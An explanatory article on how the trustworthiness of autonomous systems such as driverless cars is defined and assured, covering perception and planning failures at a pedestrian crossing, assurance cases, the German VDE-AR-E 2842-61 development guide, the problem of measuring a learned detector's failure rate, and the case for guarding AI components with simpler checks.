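# Trustworthiness of autonomous and cognitive systems: perception, deliberation and assurance

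## Autonomous and cognitive systems, and what it means for them to be trustworthy

An autonomous or cognitive system is a technical system that pursues goals in a complex environment by perceiving its surroundings, deliberating about what to do and acting, without a person controlling each step. Driverless cars and mobile robots are common examples. Many of these systems can injure people, so makers, buyers and regulators want to know whether the systems deserve trust, but engineers disagree about how to show this. Putzer and Wozniak (2020), in *A Structured Approach to Trustworthy Autonomous/Cognitive Systems*, wrote that there was no generally accepted approach to ensuring the trustworthiness of such systems.

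Putzer and Wozniak chose the label "autonomous/cognitive system" to focus on what a system does rather than the technology inside it. Such a system may include a neural network, a model whose behaviour comes from training on data, but does not have to. They list nine characteristics, and a system needs only some of them. It may sense its environment, recognise what others intend, hold higher-level goals, reach non-trivial decisions by reasoning, move things through actuators, cooperate with the people and machines around it, influence them to suit its own goals, act through a set of skills, or learn new behaviour while running.

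This list is broad. A thermostat has a sensor and an actuator, and only the requirement for complex, goal-directed behaviour excludes it. Putzer and Wozniak also include driver assistance as an example, although a human driver stays in charge. *A Conceptual Model of Operationalizable Trustworthiness for Autonomous Systems*, by Máté, Perez-Palacin and colleagues, defines the term differently, to cover anything from simple automated controllers to complex learning agents. Like Putzer and Wozniak, it distinguishes autonomy from AI, since a rule-based autopilot is autonomous without using AI and a recommendation engine uses AI without being autonomous.

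### From input to output

Putzer and Wozniak treat behaviour as a function from a system's inputs and internal state to its outputs. They split it into perception, deliberation and execution, much as roboticists split control into sensing, planning and acting.

Perception turns sensor data into a context model, the system's internal description of its present situation. It does this through narrower skills, such as fusing data from several sensors, detecting and classifying objects, and recognising intentions. The context model holds objects such as cars and people, as well as abstract items such as distances. Deliberation uses the context model to work out what to do and how, and produces a structured action plan. Execution selects the actions in the plan that are due now, taking priorities into account, and issues commands. In a car, those commands drive the brakes or the steering, and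 the car's movement changes the scene, which the sensors pick up as the next input.

The car has some of the knowledge in this loop before it sets off, such as what a pedestrian is, how a crossing works and how hard it can brake. Putzer and Wozniak call this a priori knowledge. Situational knowledge arises while the system runs, as perception, deliberation and execution apply the built-in concepts to current data. For example, the car uses the concept "pedestrian" to represent a particular pedestrian 40 metres ahead, beside the kerb. Each function mainly uses the output of the stage before it but may draw on everything the system knows. Because situational knowledge depends on built-in concepts, good sensors cannot make up for a missing one. If a car has no concept that fits a person in a wheelchair, its context model will never include such a person, however good its camera is.

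### A car approaches a crossing

For example, a car is travelling at 50 km/h in the rain towards a pedestrian crossing, and a woman is standing at the kerb 40 metres ahead. The car's cameras and laser scanner return pixels and distances. Perception picks out a shape, classifies it as a person, places it at the kerb and estimates from her stance that she will probably cross. The context model now contains a person, a crossing, a wet road and a likely step into the car's path. Deliberation weighs this against the car's goals, to reach the destination and avoid hitting anyone, and plans to slow immediately and stop at the line if she steps out. Execution sends the brake command. A fraction of a second later the loop runs again on new data, and if she has turned away, the plan changes.

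*Bringing AI to Autonomous Systems* (Sifakis, 2026) describes a similar scene, with a self-driving car and a child on the crossing, and includes a consistency check. Perception compares each new finding with what the system already knows, and if a pedestrian seems to be in an implausible place, it raises a warning or discards the data. The check removes some phantom objects, but it could also remove a real child who is somewhere children seldom are.

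If perception mistakes the woman for a signpost, the context model will contain a fixed object beside the road. Deliberation will then maintain the car's speed, which would be reasonable if the model were correct, and the car will still be doing 50 km/h when she steps out.

Deliberation can fail even when the context model is perfect. Suppose the car can brake at 7 metres per second squared on a dry road but only at 4 on this wet one, and needs half a second to react. At 50 km/h, or 13.9 metres per second, it travels 7 metres before the brakes act. Its braking distance is then v²/2a, where v is its speed and a its deceleration. This comes to 14 metres on a dry road and 24 on the wet one. If the planner uses the dry figure although the context model records a wet road, it will delay braking until the crossing is 21 metres away, but the car needs 31 metres to stop. The car will reach the crossing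 at about 33 km/h.

In both cases, an onlooker would see much the same thing, a car hitting a pedestrian. An investigator would need a record of the context model to tell which function failed. The remedy is better sensing or training data if perception failed, and a corrected planning rule if deliberation failed.

The boundary between the functions is a matter of choice. Putzer and Wozniak include intent recognition in perception, while Sifakis assigns the forecast of what others will do to a separate function that comes after perception and feeds the decision. If a car detects the woman correctly but wrongly expects her to wait, the fault would be in perception under Putzer and Wozniak's division and in the later forecasting function under Sifakis's.

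### Situational awareness

Sifakis's name for that forecasting function is situation awareness, a term from the study of human operators. Mica Endsley, a human factors researcher, gave it a formal definition in 1995, and IEEE's *Situational Awareness*, a reference page, sets out the levels: perceiving the elements of the environment within a volume of time and space, comprehending what they mean, and projecting their likely future status. (AI researchers also use the phrase for a language model's knowledge of itself, which is a different subject.)

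At the crossing, perceiving means registering a person, a kerb and painted stripes. Comprehending means also recognising that she is waiting where traffic must give way to her, and projecting means predicting that she will probably be in the lane two seconds from now. An object detector, the component that marks and labels people and vehicles in a camera image, works only at the level of perceiving. Even a perfect detection score would not show whether the car represents her right of way or expects her to use it. Test results for a detector therefore support only part of a claim about situational awareness.

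Endsley was describing people, and "comprehension" in a machine need not mean human understanding. An engineer can use the word more modestly, for a context model that links the person, the crossing and the rule about giving way. The views of trustworthiness differ on whether such a model is enough.

### Trust and trustworthiness

Trust is a state of mind in the person who depends on a system, while trustworthiness is a property of the system itself. Máté and colleagues point out that either can exist without the other, since users may fail to trust a sound system because they cannot assess it, or may trust a system that does not deserve it.

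People can rely on a system without trusting it. Devitt (2018), in *Trustworthiness of Autonomous Systems*, observes that people accept the privacy policies of apps they do not trust because the services are too useful to give up. Heavy use is therefore poor evidence of trust, and worse evidence of trustworthiness. Trust can also fall faster than the facts warrant. Devitt notes that the first fatal crash involving Tesla's Autopilot drew disproportionate media scrutiny, although human drivers regularly crash because of perceptual errors.

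In *Trust, Trustworthiness, and Assurance of AI and Autonomy*, a paper for the Institute for Defense Analyses, a US research organisation, Tate (2021) gives an example of evidence aimed only at trust. When American Airlines brought the Boeing 737 Max back into service, it publicised that the company's president, the captain's wife and the first officer's mother were on the first flight. This may have reassured passengers, but a regulator could learn nothing about the aircraft from it.

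Engineers still have to consider human attitudes, because people are part of how many systems work. Tate considers a system trustworthy only if the people it is intended to work with will dependably use it correctly. A car that needs its driver to act decisively after hours of boredom fails that condition, no matter how good its software is.

### Four definitions

Researchers have not agreed on what trustworthiness comprises. Máté and colleagues searched the literature, gathered 128 works, and found taxonomies ranging from 5 characteristics to more than 40. Four definitions illustrate the range, and an example helps to distinguish them. Suppose the car does stop for the woman, but only because it registered a reflection on the wet road as an obstacle, and the woman herself never entered its context model.

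Putzer and Wozniak use "trustworthiness" as a collective term for a set of aspects that each project chooses. Possible aspects include safety, security, privacy, usability, ethical and legal compliance, reliability, availability, maintainability and intended functionality. They call these properties emergent because engineers cannot implement them directly, as they would a feature. A failure is a shortfall in any aspect on the project's list, so the lucky stop exposes a failure if the list includes reliability. This freedom suits an approach meant for medicine and aviation as well as cars, but it also lets two makers mean different things by "trustworthy". Each project must also settle conflicts between aspects, such as security and usability. *Assessing Trustworthiness of Autonomous Systems* (Chance, Abeywickrama and colleagues, 2023) instead uses a common list, which groups qualities found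 in the literature into eight categories. One of these, "regulatability", concerns how easily others can verify and understand the system.

ISO/IEC's *Trustworthiness* (2022), a vocabulary for information technology, defines the term more briefly, as the "ability to meet stakeholders' expectations in a verifiable way". A group in ISO/IEC JTC 1, the two international standards bodies' joint committee for information technology, reached this wording by collecting existing material and distilling what it had in common. Verifying here includes measuring, and demonstrating by objective evidence. A system can therefore fail by not meeting people's expectations, or by meeting them when nobody can show that it does. The car that stopped by luck did what the woman expected, but it fails under this definition because its maker has no evidence that it will stop for the next person.

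Defining trustworthiness as meeting "expectations" is weak because different people expect different things of the same system. Máté and colleagues examine a robot vacuum cleaner and find that its users give little thought to safety or accountability, while certification agencies insist on evidence of both.

Trustworthiness can also be defined by results. On this definition, a system is trustworthy if its design, engineering and operation produce good outcomes and limit harmful ones. The lucky stop then counts as a success, because the woman crossed unhurt, and the defect would show only over many crossings, on the days when no reflection appeared. The definition is easiest to apply once a system has been in use for some time, but a regulator has to decide before release, when it is hardest to apply.

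Sifakis requires both behavioural properties, which an observer can judge from inputs and outputs alone, and cognitive properties, which depend on what the system knows and how it uses that knowledge to decide. On his account, a car that stops for a person by luck meets the behavioural requirement but not the cognitive one, because it had no knowledge of the person.

### Safety and the two sources of harm

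Safety appears in nearly all the frameworks that Máté and colleagues reviewed. Here it means the absence of unreasonable risk of harm, not of all risk, since any car on the road could hurt someone. ISO/IEC's definition sounds stricter, because it requires that a system not lead to a state that endangers life, health, property or the environment, but it applies only "under defined conditions". For a car, these conditions are its operating domain, meaning the places, weather, speeds and traffic in which its makers intend it to work. Putzer and Wozniak make the related point that most hazards come from putting a system into an environment, not from the system itself. A claim of safety with no stated domain is hard to test, because nobody can tell which situations it covers.

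Within the domain, harm can come from a malfunction, such as a failed camera, a memory error that corrupts a distance, or a programming mistake that makes the software depart from its design. It can also come from a function that works as built but is not good enough for the situation. Putzer and Wozniak note that the older safety standards deal with malfunction, and that a 2019 specification for road vehicles added insufficient functions and reasonably foreseeable misuse. The Tesla crash looks like a case of insufficiency because, by Devitt's account, the car could not distinguish light reflected by a truck from light reflected by the sky, which can happen without a malfunction.

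The planner's use of the dry-road braking figure could be either kind of failure, depending on the written design. If the design called for an adjustment on wet roads and the code left it out, the car malfunctioned. If nobody had thought about wet roads, the car worked as designed, but the design was inadequate.

Putzer and Wozniak observe that a neural network has no explicit requirements specification, because its requirements are implicit in the data that developers collect to train it. When such a network mistakes a woman for a signpost, an engineer can't point to a written requirement that it violated or a broken part to replace. Much of traditional safety engineering consists of tracing requirements down to parts and checking the parts against them. That method is hard to apply to a neural network, which is a large part of why learned perception is so contentious.

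### Assurance and the assurance case

A system may be safe even if no one has the evidence to know it. Tate compares machine learning today with the early days of civil engineering, when it was often easier to build a bridge than to know how much weight it could support. Assurance is justified confidence, based on evidence, that a system has a stated property. Tate calls a system assured when the relevant authorities have enough of this confidence in its trustworthiness to authorise its use in specified contexts. How much confidence is enough depends on who is deciding and on the risks and benefits of that use.

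An assurance case sets out the justification as a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system has the required properties in a stated context. Engineers call it a safety case when the property is safety. For the car, the top claim might be that it poses no unreasonable risk to people at crossings on city streets at up to 50 km/h. This would rest on narrower claims that perception detects people at the kerb early enough, that deliberation plans a timely stop whenever the context model is right, and that the brakes deliver the deceleration assumed in the plan. Each claim would need its own evidence, perhaps detection results on recorded street scenes for the first, an analysis of the planner for the second, and brake tests on wet and dry roads for the third.

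Writing the argument down lets a critic challenge specific parts of it. If all the street scenes come from dry days, the evidence doesn't support the claim about perception in rain, and the maker must either collect more evidence or narrow the operating domain. The critic can also ask whether the narrower claims together establish the top one. In this example they may not, because if "registers" means only that perception detects a person, no claim covers the woman whom the car detects but wrongly expects to wait.

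A single assurance case will rarely serve every purpose. Permission to run a car on a test range needs a different argument from certification for public roads. The argument also depends on the audience, since, as Tate notes, vendors want to know that their liability is acceptable, and regulators want to know that the system conforms to the law. The form of an assurance case does not determine what evidence belongs in it, and the main views of trustworthiness disagree about what that evidence should be.

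- Trustworthiness comes from a controlled development process, in which each phase from the first requirements to monitoring after release leaves evidence that the team used suitable methods.
- Designers should rely on AI as little as possible and put guards around what remains, that is, simpler components that check or override it while the system runs.
- The learned perception component needs assurance of its own, with evidence about its training data and about how well it performs across the operating domain.
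- Correct behaviour is not enough, so evaluators must examine how the system decides, including what it knows and which rules and goals it applies.
- A system's record in service is the best guide, and evaluators should judge it by the harm that occurs over long use in real conditions.

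## Trustworthiness built in through a controlled development process

Without a controlled development process, developers may be unable to show that their system is trustworthy. Suppose a carmaker's engineers collect street scenes from wherever they can, train a few dozen networks to detect pedestrians and keep the one with the best score. Two years later a regulator asks whether any test scenes were also in the training set, how the labellers treated people half hidden by parked cars, and which hazards the team considered. Nobody can answer these questions by inspecting the network, which is a large collection of numbers. The network may be an excellent detector, but if the engineers kept no records, they have only its score to put into an assurance case and cannot show how far that score can be trusted.

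Putzer and Wozniak count this unstructured, ad hoc development among the main obstacles to qualifying autonomous/cognitive systems, especially those with AI components. They hold that trustworthiness emerges from everything engineers do while developing a system. An argument that a system is trustworthy therefore has to draw on all of that work, which is possible only if the work followed a structure and produced evidence. They expect the proof to come from process documentation, the use of suitable methods and the capability of the designers.

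Testing the finished product can't easily replace this evidence. In *Artificial intelligence*, an interview with Putzer and his colleague Harald Rueß published by the Bavarian research institute fortiss, Rueß puts the success rate of good image recognition at perhaps 95 to 98 per cent, but says a traffic-sign reader in a safety-critical system would need significantly more than 99.9999 per cent. If a component gets through n independent trials without an error, a tester can be 95 per cent confident that its error rate is below about 3/n. Showing a rate below one in a million therefore takes about three million error-free trials, and a retrained version would need another three million. Few teams can run that many trials, so they need other grounds for confidence, such as knowledge of how the component was developed.

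Engineers have met this difficulty before, with ordinary software. Putzer recalls in the interview that engineers had worked out failure rates for electronics over decades of testing. Software doesn't wear out, so failure rates didn't suit it, and developers turned to systematic design methods that prevent mistakes. Rueß credits standards from the 1970s and 1980s with making software-based flight control possible, and says no commercial aircraft has crashed solely because of a software malfunction.

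In the Boeing 737 Max crashes of 2018 and 2019, flight control software repeatedly pushed the nose down because one sensor gave a false reading, and the crews could not recover. The software worked as its designers intended, but they had misjudged how reliable the sensor was and how the pilots would respond. A team can discover such mistakes only by also examining the people and equipment the software works with.

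### The reference lifecycle

Putzer and Wozniak modelled their "reference lifecycle" on IEC 61508, the general standard for the functional safety of electronic systems. Under that standard, a maker follows a prescribed "safety lifecycle" and supplies a safety case with the product. Putzer and Wozniak added a level above the system, to cover its users and surroundings, and a separate branch for AI. Their lifecycle orders its phases by logical dependency but sets no schedule, so a team may go through them once or several times. *Trustworthy Autonomous/Cognitive Systems*, a later version of their paper, states explicitly that the lifecycle also forms the core of VDE-AR-E 2842-61, an application guide from VDE, the German association for electrical engineering.

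In the first phase, initiation, the team works out what it will develop, where and how people will use it, and what trustworthiness requires of it. The team also fits the project to the company's processes and finds competent people. For a car that has to stop at pedestrian crossings, the team might choose safety, security, reliability and legal compliance as its aspects of trustworthiness. Under the guide's definition, quoted in an article on the guide by the Johner Institute, a German consultancy for makers of medical devices, the chosen set "remains unchanged throughout the project". This restriction is useful because a maker could otherwise drop reliability after bad test results.

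The next level is the solution level, where the "solution" is the whole setting, including the car, its passengers, the woman at the kerb, other drivers and the crossing. The team settles conflicts among the customer's requirements and then describes the solution with two models.

The black-box model covers what an observer could see from outside the car, including its interfaces, behaviour and cooperation with people. It also sets out which tasks belong to the car and which belong to people. If a driver supervises the car, the team may make the driver responsible for taking over when rain blocks the camera's view. A driverless car must notice the problem and slow down by itself, so it requires far more of the system around the detector, even if the detector is the same.

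The white-box model breaks the car's behaviour down into the skills that produce it, such as detecting a person, recognising that person's intention and planning a stop. The model is still functional and abstract, and the team has not yet decided which skills will use a neural network. By the end of this phase, the team has defined the solution, a concept for cooperation, a functional architecture and criteria for accepting both the cooperation and the behaviour.

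### Why the search for hazards starts at the solution level

A team cannot tell how dangerous a pedestrian detector's errors are until it knows where the detector will operate. If the detector misses a person, a delivery robot moving at walking pace may bruise that person's shin, while a car at 50 km/h may kill them, even if both use the same network with the same error rate.

Some hazards arise even when every component works. Suppose the car slows for a bend just before the crossing, and the woman takes this as an invitation to cross. The detector has found her, the planner has followed its rules and the brakes work, but she has misread the car. A team that examined only the components would probably overlook this danger. In the interview, Putzer gives an industrial example in which a robot brings together a baggage vehicle and a conveyor, and the team has to analyse the interaction as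 well as each machine.

Putzer and Wozniak argue that the older standards tacitly assume a closed environment, in which engineers can list the relevant conditions beforehand. Their solution level gives engineers a place in the project to deal with an open environment, but it does not guarantee that they will think of everything. Rueß and Burton (2022), in *Safe AI*, point out that an open environment contains conditions that nobody knew or could have known about, and that the domain can shift after release. Specifications will therefore have gaps, however carefully the team works. A documented hazard search at least lets a reviewer see which situations the team considered and ask about the missing ones.

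### AI as a third technology

At the system level, engineers turn the solution concept into an architecture and allocate requirements to its parts. They do the same for subsystems where necessary and record how each requirement follows from the one above. For example, because the car needs 31 metres to stop from 50 km/h on a wet road, the engineers might require the detector to register a person at the kerb from at least 40 metres. Anyone who later wants to relax the 40-metre requirement can trace it back to the stopping distance and see the consequences.

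Engineers build the parts at the technology level, where Putzer and Wozniak put AI beside hardware and software as a third technology. The guide refers engineers to existing standards for hardware and software elements, according to the abstract of part 5 in AI Standards Hub's catalogue entry *Development and trustworthiness of autonomous/cognitive systems* (2022).

A neural network runs as software, and Putzer and Wozniak compare its development with that of conventional software step by step. Choosing an AI algorithm is like choosing a programming language, and deciding on the number of layers in a network is like designing a software architecture. The two differ at implementation because a network's requirements lie in its training data and not in a written specification, which supports putting neural networks in a separate category.

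The technologies also fail in different ways. In the interview, Putzer describes random faults, mainly in hardware, and systematic faults, such as programming mistakes, then adds a third type that comes from uncertainty. For example, a detector that is not malfunctioning may still miss a woman under a large umbrella because nothing in its training data resembled her.

There is some evidence against such a firm distinction. Putzer and Wozniak cite a 2018 analysis by Rick Salay and colleagues of 34 methods that ISO 26262, the functional safety standard for road vehicles, lists for developing software units. Most of the methods could apply to machine learning, and seven would need adaptation. But one of the methods that carries over is the proper initialisation of variables, which protects the code that runs the network but doesn't address a lack of examples with umbrellas in the training set.

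### Taking a pedestrian detector through its blueprint

Each requirement that reaches the technology level has a trustworthiness performance level (TPL). Putzer and Wozniak introduce this value because engineers measure different aspects of trustworthiness differently. Safety engineers grade integrity, security engineers grade assurance, and both have to allow for uncertainty. The team has to reconcile these measures during risk analysis, but the person who builds a component mainly needs to know how well it must perform, so the TPL has only one dimension. For example, a requirement to detect a person at the kerb might get a high TPL, because a miss could kill her, while a requirement to ignore a drifting plastic bag might get a lower one.

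Putzer and Wozniak's paper contains no scale for the TPL and no rule for combining safety, privacy and the rest into it. A single level also doesn't show which of these made it high. If a requirement has a high level because of privacy, more road testing will not satisfy it, but the developer has to look back through the records to learn that privacy was the reason.

The developer then picks an AI blueprint, a template process for developing one kind of AI. Each blueprint has inputs, outputs, a sequence of design phases and a set of qualifications. Different AI methods need different blueprints. Putzer and Wozniak compare a deep neural network that learns from labelled images with STRIPS, a purely symbolic planning technique, and find that developing one has almost nothing in common with developing the other. A standard can cover both, as well as methods not yet invented, as long as every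 blueprint takes the same kind of input and produces the same kind of output.

Their own example is a blueprint for neural networks with supervised learning, laid out as a V, with design steps down one side and the matching tests up the other. As Putzer describes the work in the interview, the developers first gather data and measure how well it covers every type of road user and every kind of weather. After training, they test the network on scenes it has not seen and count how many people it mistakes for bushes and how many bushes for people. They also use heat maps, which mark the parts of an image that contributed most to a result. In one project, the heat maps showed that a network recognised pedestrians mainly by their feet. A parked car hides the feet of a person behind it, so car developers would need many more training scenes of that sort.

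This case is good evidence for the process view. The network would have scored well on a test set in which most people's feet were visible, and the developers found the weakness because their process included an analysis step after training. Rueß describes a similar problem with a network trained to steer, which simply followed the median strip and had trouble at the first bridge.

The blueprint delivers the finished detector, its documentation and a confidence value, λ_AI. Engineers then integrate the detector into the car and check the system against its technical design by inspection, walkthrough and simulation. They might confirm that a detection at 40 metres reaches the planner in time. They then check the whole solution against the acceptance criteria from the solution level, perhaps with actors at a crossing on a test track. At release, they compile the assurance case, assess it and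 state the criteria for going into production.

After the car goes on sale, the maker monitors it in use and takes corrective and preventive action, which part 6 of the guide covers. If drivers report late braking for people with umbrellas, the informal team would have to start by guessing, but a team following the guide can check whether the data specification mentioned umbrellas, whether the collected scenes contained them and whether the tests measured these cases separately.

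Putzer and Wozniak go further and write that executing a blueprint yields an AI element with a predefined quality level, including a guarantee that it meets defined dependability requirements. A blueprint can support such a guarantee only if someone has shown that components built with it reach that level. There is little such evidence for neural networks, so much depends on λ_AI.

### What λ_AI would have to measure

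Putzer and Wozniak describe λ_AI as similar in concept to λ, the hardware failure rate in ISO 26262, but say it has to be calculated differently. They left the method of calculation to later papers.

This approach works well for hardware. For example, a memory chip that fails at a rate of 100 times per billion hours has about a 0.08 per cent chance of failing over 8,000 hours of driving, whether the car meets many pedestrians in that time or none. Heat and vibration affect the rate, but engineers can correct for a handful of such stresses.

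A detector's errors depend on what is in front of it. Imagine one that misses 1 per cent of pedestrians in dry weather and 10 per cent in rain. If r is the share of encounters that happen in rain, the overall miss rate is

1% × (1 − r) + 10% × r.

If 100 of 1,000 encounters happen in rain, the detector misses 10 of those 100 people and 9 of the 900 in dry weather, or 1.9 per cent overall. If half the encounters happen in rain, the same detector misses 5.5 per cent. A maker who sold the car in both dry Seville and rainy Bergen would therefore need two values of λ_AI, and a maker who tested only in dry summer weather could truthfully report 1 per cent.

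The figure for λ_AI also needs a unit. Engineers measure hardware failures per hour, whereas a miss rate for pedestrians is per encounter. To add λ_AI to the failure rates of the camera and the brakes, an engineer must therefore know how many pedestrians the vehicle encounters per hour. At a miss rate of 1.9 per cent, 20 encounters an hour produce 0.38 misses an hour, and two encounters an hour produce 0.038.

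Redundancy is also harder to assess for detectors than for chips. Two chips with independent random faults seldom fail together, and engineers can estimate how often they will by multiplying their failure probabilities. Suppose the car has two detectors, each with the miss rates above, and their errors are independent within any one kind of weather. If a tenth of encounters happen in rain, each detector misses 1.9 per cent of people overall, and multiplying the two rates gives a 0.036 per cent chance that both miss the same person. The true figure is 0.109 per cent, about three times as high, because rain makes both detectors worse at once. Real detectors trained on similar data would probably share even more blind spots.

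Even in a fixed mix of conditions, the measured recognition rate comes from a sample. Fraunhofer IKS's *Machine learning metrics as indicator for AI safety* gives the example of a network that recognises 470 of 480 construction signs, about 98 per cent, and raises the question of how far to trust that value. If the 480 signs were a random sample, ordinary statistics would put the true miss rate between about 1 and 4 per cent. More signs would narrow the range, but only for roads like those in the sample.

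Developers also cannot take λ_AI from the confidence score that a network attaches to each answer. Fraunhofer IKS's *Determining uncertainty, part 1* explains that these scores are not probabilities, even though they often lie between 0 and 1 and add up to 1, and that a network can give a wrong answer a high score. Many networks are not well calibrated. A well-calibrated network with an average confidence of 70 per cent is right about 70 per cent of the time.

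One way to keep λ_AI meaningful is to tie it to a stated operating domain, with a separate value for each set of conditions. This is easy for the invented detector, which has only two sets of conditions. On real streets, light, traffic, people's clothing, road surface and much else vary. Rueß and Burton consider splitting the operating context by n yes-or-no features into 2ⁿ cells, and judge this impractical for many contexts of interest. Twenty features give more than a million cells. Showing a miss rate below 1 per cent in each cell would take about 300 error-free encounters per cell, or over 300 million in total.

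The lifecycle offers some help with this. The team has to describe the environment at the start, including the mix of conditions it uses to calculate the rate, and monitoring after release can show that the real mix is different. If the fleet's records show that half of all encounters take place in rain, the team can recalculate the rate and restrict the car's use in wet weather. This works as long as the rates within each condition stay the same. If people start using a new kind of scooter, the old rates no longer apply, and the team has to test again.

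### Rueß and Burton on reducing uncertainty

Nobody seems to have published a settled definition of λ_AI since 2020. The closest later work is by Rueß and Burton, who treat much the same quantity as the probability that a perception unit is faulty, meaning that it violates its safety specification. In their approach, engineers would identify all relevant sources of uncertainty about a system's behaviour, estimate each one, trace its effects forwards and backwards through the system's computations, and combine the results across the architecture. They would then change the design until the total uncertainty falls below a limit set by the risk analysis.

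For a pedestrian detector, the sources of uncertainty include camera noise, the network's response to scenes unlike its training data, and the choice of that data. Rueß and Burton remark that five hours of driving on a highway in Alaska adds less to a picture of real traffic than driving at the Gate of India. The car can also respond to uncertainty while driving, for example by using additional sensing when another vehicle's position is uncertain, before deciding how to brake.

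To get from a faulty component to an unsafe car, Rueß and Burton use Bayes' rule:

P(failure | faulty) × P(faulty) = P(faulty | failure) × P(failure).

"Failure" means that the whole system acts unsafely. If every other part is perfect, perception must be at fault whenever the car fails, so P(faulty | failure) equals 1. The chance of failure is then the chance of a perception fault multiplied by the chance that such a fault causes a failure. Suppose that each encounter with a pedestrian is one trial and that one miss in 20 puts someone in danger. The invented detector then endangers about one person in 1,050 if a tenth of encounters happen in rain, and about one in 360 if half do. The real risk in rain would be higher, because a car that notices a person late also needs longer to stop on a wet road.

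The formula requires an estimate of the chance of a perception fault, and Rueß and Burton suggest two ways to get one. Developers can train several networks from different starting points and use the spread of their answers to measure uncertainty. This reveals doubt where the networks disagree, but not where they all make the same mistake because certain scenes were missing from the data. Alternatively, developers can derive a figure from the assurance case by assigning degrees of confidence to its evidence and arguments and combining them. Rueß and Burton warn that the usual methods for this can give implausible results, and that safety engineers have no good reason to rely on them without strong evidence that the figures are trustworthy.

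They also mention the probability that a component is perfect, which assessors would judge from extreme scrutiny of its development, artefacts and code. This is the most direct way to express the quality of a development process as a number. It suits a small planning program much better than a pedestrian detector, because we already know the detector will sometimes miss people.

Rueß and Burton are uneasy about process-based standards in general. Such standards, they write, prescribe activities and treat a system as safe if its makers have carried them out, although engineers do not yet have enough experience with AI to know which activities are good practice. They prefer a safety case built on evidence about the actual product. Their criticism is notable because Rueß had a leading role in developing the German guide. It applies to the AI blueprint if makers take completing its steps as proof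 of quality, but not to all of the lifecycle, which includes tests of the finished car and ends in an assurance case.

### The guide and its reception

A fortiss-led working group at DKE, the German commission for electrical and electronic standards, produced the guide. fortiss (2020) announced it as the first standard for AI systems with the necessary technical depth, and reported that Japan wanted to adopt it unchanged. In the announcement, fortiss also acknowledged that developers could build a fully automated vehicle but could not yet verify its safety in all driving situations. In the interview, Putzer said that companies in rail, aerospace, automotive and IT would soon use version 1.0, and that their experience would lead to a version 2.0 with less red tape for small firms.

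Progress was slower than that. Parts 1, 2 and 6, on terms, management and the time after release, came out in mid-2021. The core parts, 3 to 5, cover the solution, system and technology levels. In September 2023 VDE (2023) declared the guide complete at almost 600 pages and offered all six parts for sale. The current edition of part 3, VDE's *Development and trustworthiness of autonomous/cognitive systems* (2025), took effect on 1 July 2025, and VDE gives the same month for parts 4 and 5.

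Documented uses of the guide are hard to find. OECD's *Catalogue of Tools & Metrics for Trustworthy AI* lists part 1, but the listing does not show that anyone has built a product with the guide. When VDE announced the complete guide, Ralph Welge, co-chair of the working group, asked industry to try it out so that the group could improve it, and said there were still gaps in verification methods. The most direct test of the process view would be to compare systems developed under the guide with systems developed some other way, but nobody outside the companies concerned can do this without published projects.

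Standard-setters are also still working out how to measure uncertainty. Fraunhofer IESE's *UncertAInty* describes a 30-month German project that contributes to ISO/IEC TS 25223, an international specification on the subject. If it succeeds, blueprint authors may get an agreed way to calculate something like λ_AI.

The fullest outside commentary is the Johner Institute's article, written before the core parts were on sale. It praises the guide's systematic approach, largely comprehensive terminology and coverage of the whole lifecycle, and recommends it to anyone who develops AI systems. Putzer and Rasmus Adler of the research institute Fraunhofer IESE contributed to the article, so the praise is not independent.

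The Johner Institute finds the guide "a bit academic" in places and some of its sentences imprecise, and regrets that VDE had postponed part 7, which was to explain how to apply the rest. It also notes that the guide did not yet define "risk" or "hazard", or specify which solution engineers should use for which risk. The missing definitions are a weakness because the method begins with a search for hazards, although later editions may have added them.

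Another complaint is about the guide's structure. Each section sets objectives, which are divided into tasks and then activities. In the part 3 section on the trustworthiness concept, the Johner Institute found that one objective and one task had identical wording, to define the applicable aspects of trustworthiness, and that an activity said almost the same thing. A team could satisfy all three by writing one list, and checking them off would tell an assessor only that the list existed.

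For now, few makers are under pressure to use the guide. It is not a harmonised standard, which makers can follow to be presumed compliant with EU law, and the Johner Institute reported that nobody planned to make it one. The institute also thought auditors of medical devices were unlikely to require the guide.

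## Relying on AI as little as possible and guarding it

Engineers who follow the German guide need a value for λ_AI, but there is no settled way to calculate it. They could instead design a system whose safety hardly depends on how good its learned parts are. Bloomfield and Rushby call this the dependability perspective in their 2024 report, *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective* (revised June 2025). They expect learned components to fail occasionally and rely on simpler parts to catch the failures before anyone gets hurt.

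They contrast it with seeking assurance for the learned components themselves, which they call the "trustworthiness perspective", using the word more narrowly than usual. Real systems can fall anywhere between the two, depending on how much of the assurance case rests on the AI.

### Why understanding matters

Bloomfield and Rushby begin with how rarely a critical system may fail. Aircraft makers must show that they expect no catastrophic failure in the whole life of a fleet, which means no more than about one per billion flight hours. The public may be just as strict with driverless cars. Herbert Diess, a former head of Volkswagen, said it would be a disaster if they caused even 320 deaths a year in Germany, a tenth of the country's road deaths. Bloomfield and Rushby therefore think it plausible that the cars will have to be 100 or even 1,000 times safer than human drivers.

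Testing alone can't establish such rates, since a billion hours is about 115,000 years. Aircraft engineers also examine how a system works and how its makers built it, until they have good reason to believe it has few or no faults.

This understanding makes each hour of testing stronger evidence that a system is reliable. If a system runs for n hours without failing and engineers know nothing else about it, the chance that it will run for another n hours without failing is about even. Bloomfield and Rushby calculate that if the engineers were 95 per cent confident before the run that the system had no faults, they can expect about 10n more hours without a failure. Engineers can gain this confidence in a small braking program by reading the code, tracing it to its requirements and proving properties of it. Nobody can work out where a neural network will fail by studying the numbers inside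 it.

For this reason, Bloomfield and Rushby rule out fault avoidance (building components without faults) as the main strategy for learned components. They turn to fault tolerance, in which the system detects and corrects an error before it causes a failure. Where that doesn't work, engineers can still try to make the failure safe, as when a faulty train stops.

They also distrust AI that follows written rules. The "expert systems" of the 1980s drew conclusions from large sets of rules, and individually reasonable rules could contradict each other or leave gaps when combined. Engineers had already used much the same remedy for off-the-shelf software of uncertain origin when they had to include it in critical systems.

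### Safe use of AI

Bloomfield and Rushby (2025) write in *AI Assurance Needs a Systems Engineering Approach* that, as AI takes over more of a system, work shifts from the "safe use of AI" to "safe AI". They consider this the wrong priority.

Bloomfield and Rushby argue, as the German guide does with its solution level, that hazards depend on how a system will be used, so a general claim that a network is safe doesn't tell engineers how much protection to add. They also consider it intrinsically difficult to make an opaque network trustworthy, and say that trying to do so typically yields little credible assurance, whereas building an external check is ordinary, if demanding, engineering. They want regulators to focus on the deployed system, and to encourage or require external monitoring, separation of critical parts and safe responses to failure. Their two-page position paper has no experiments,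 so the strength of its argument depends on whether engineers can build guards that are good enough.

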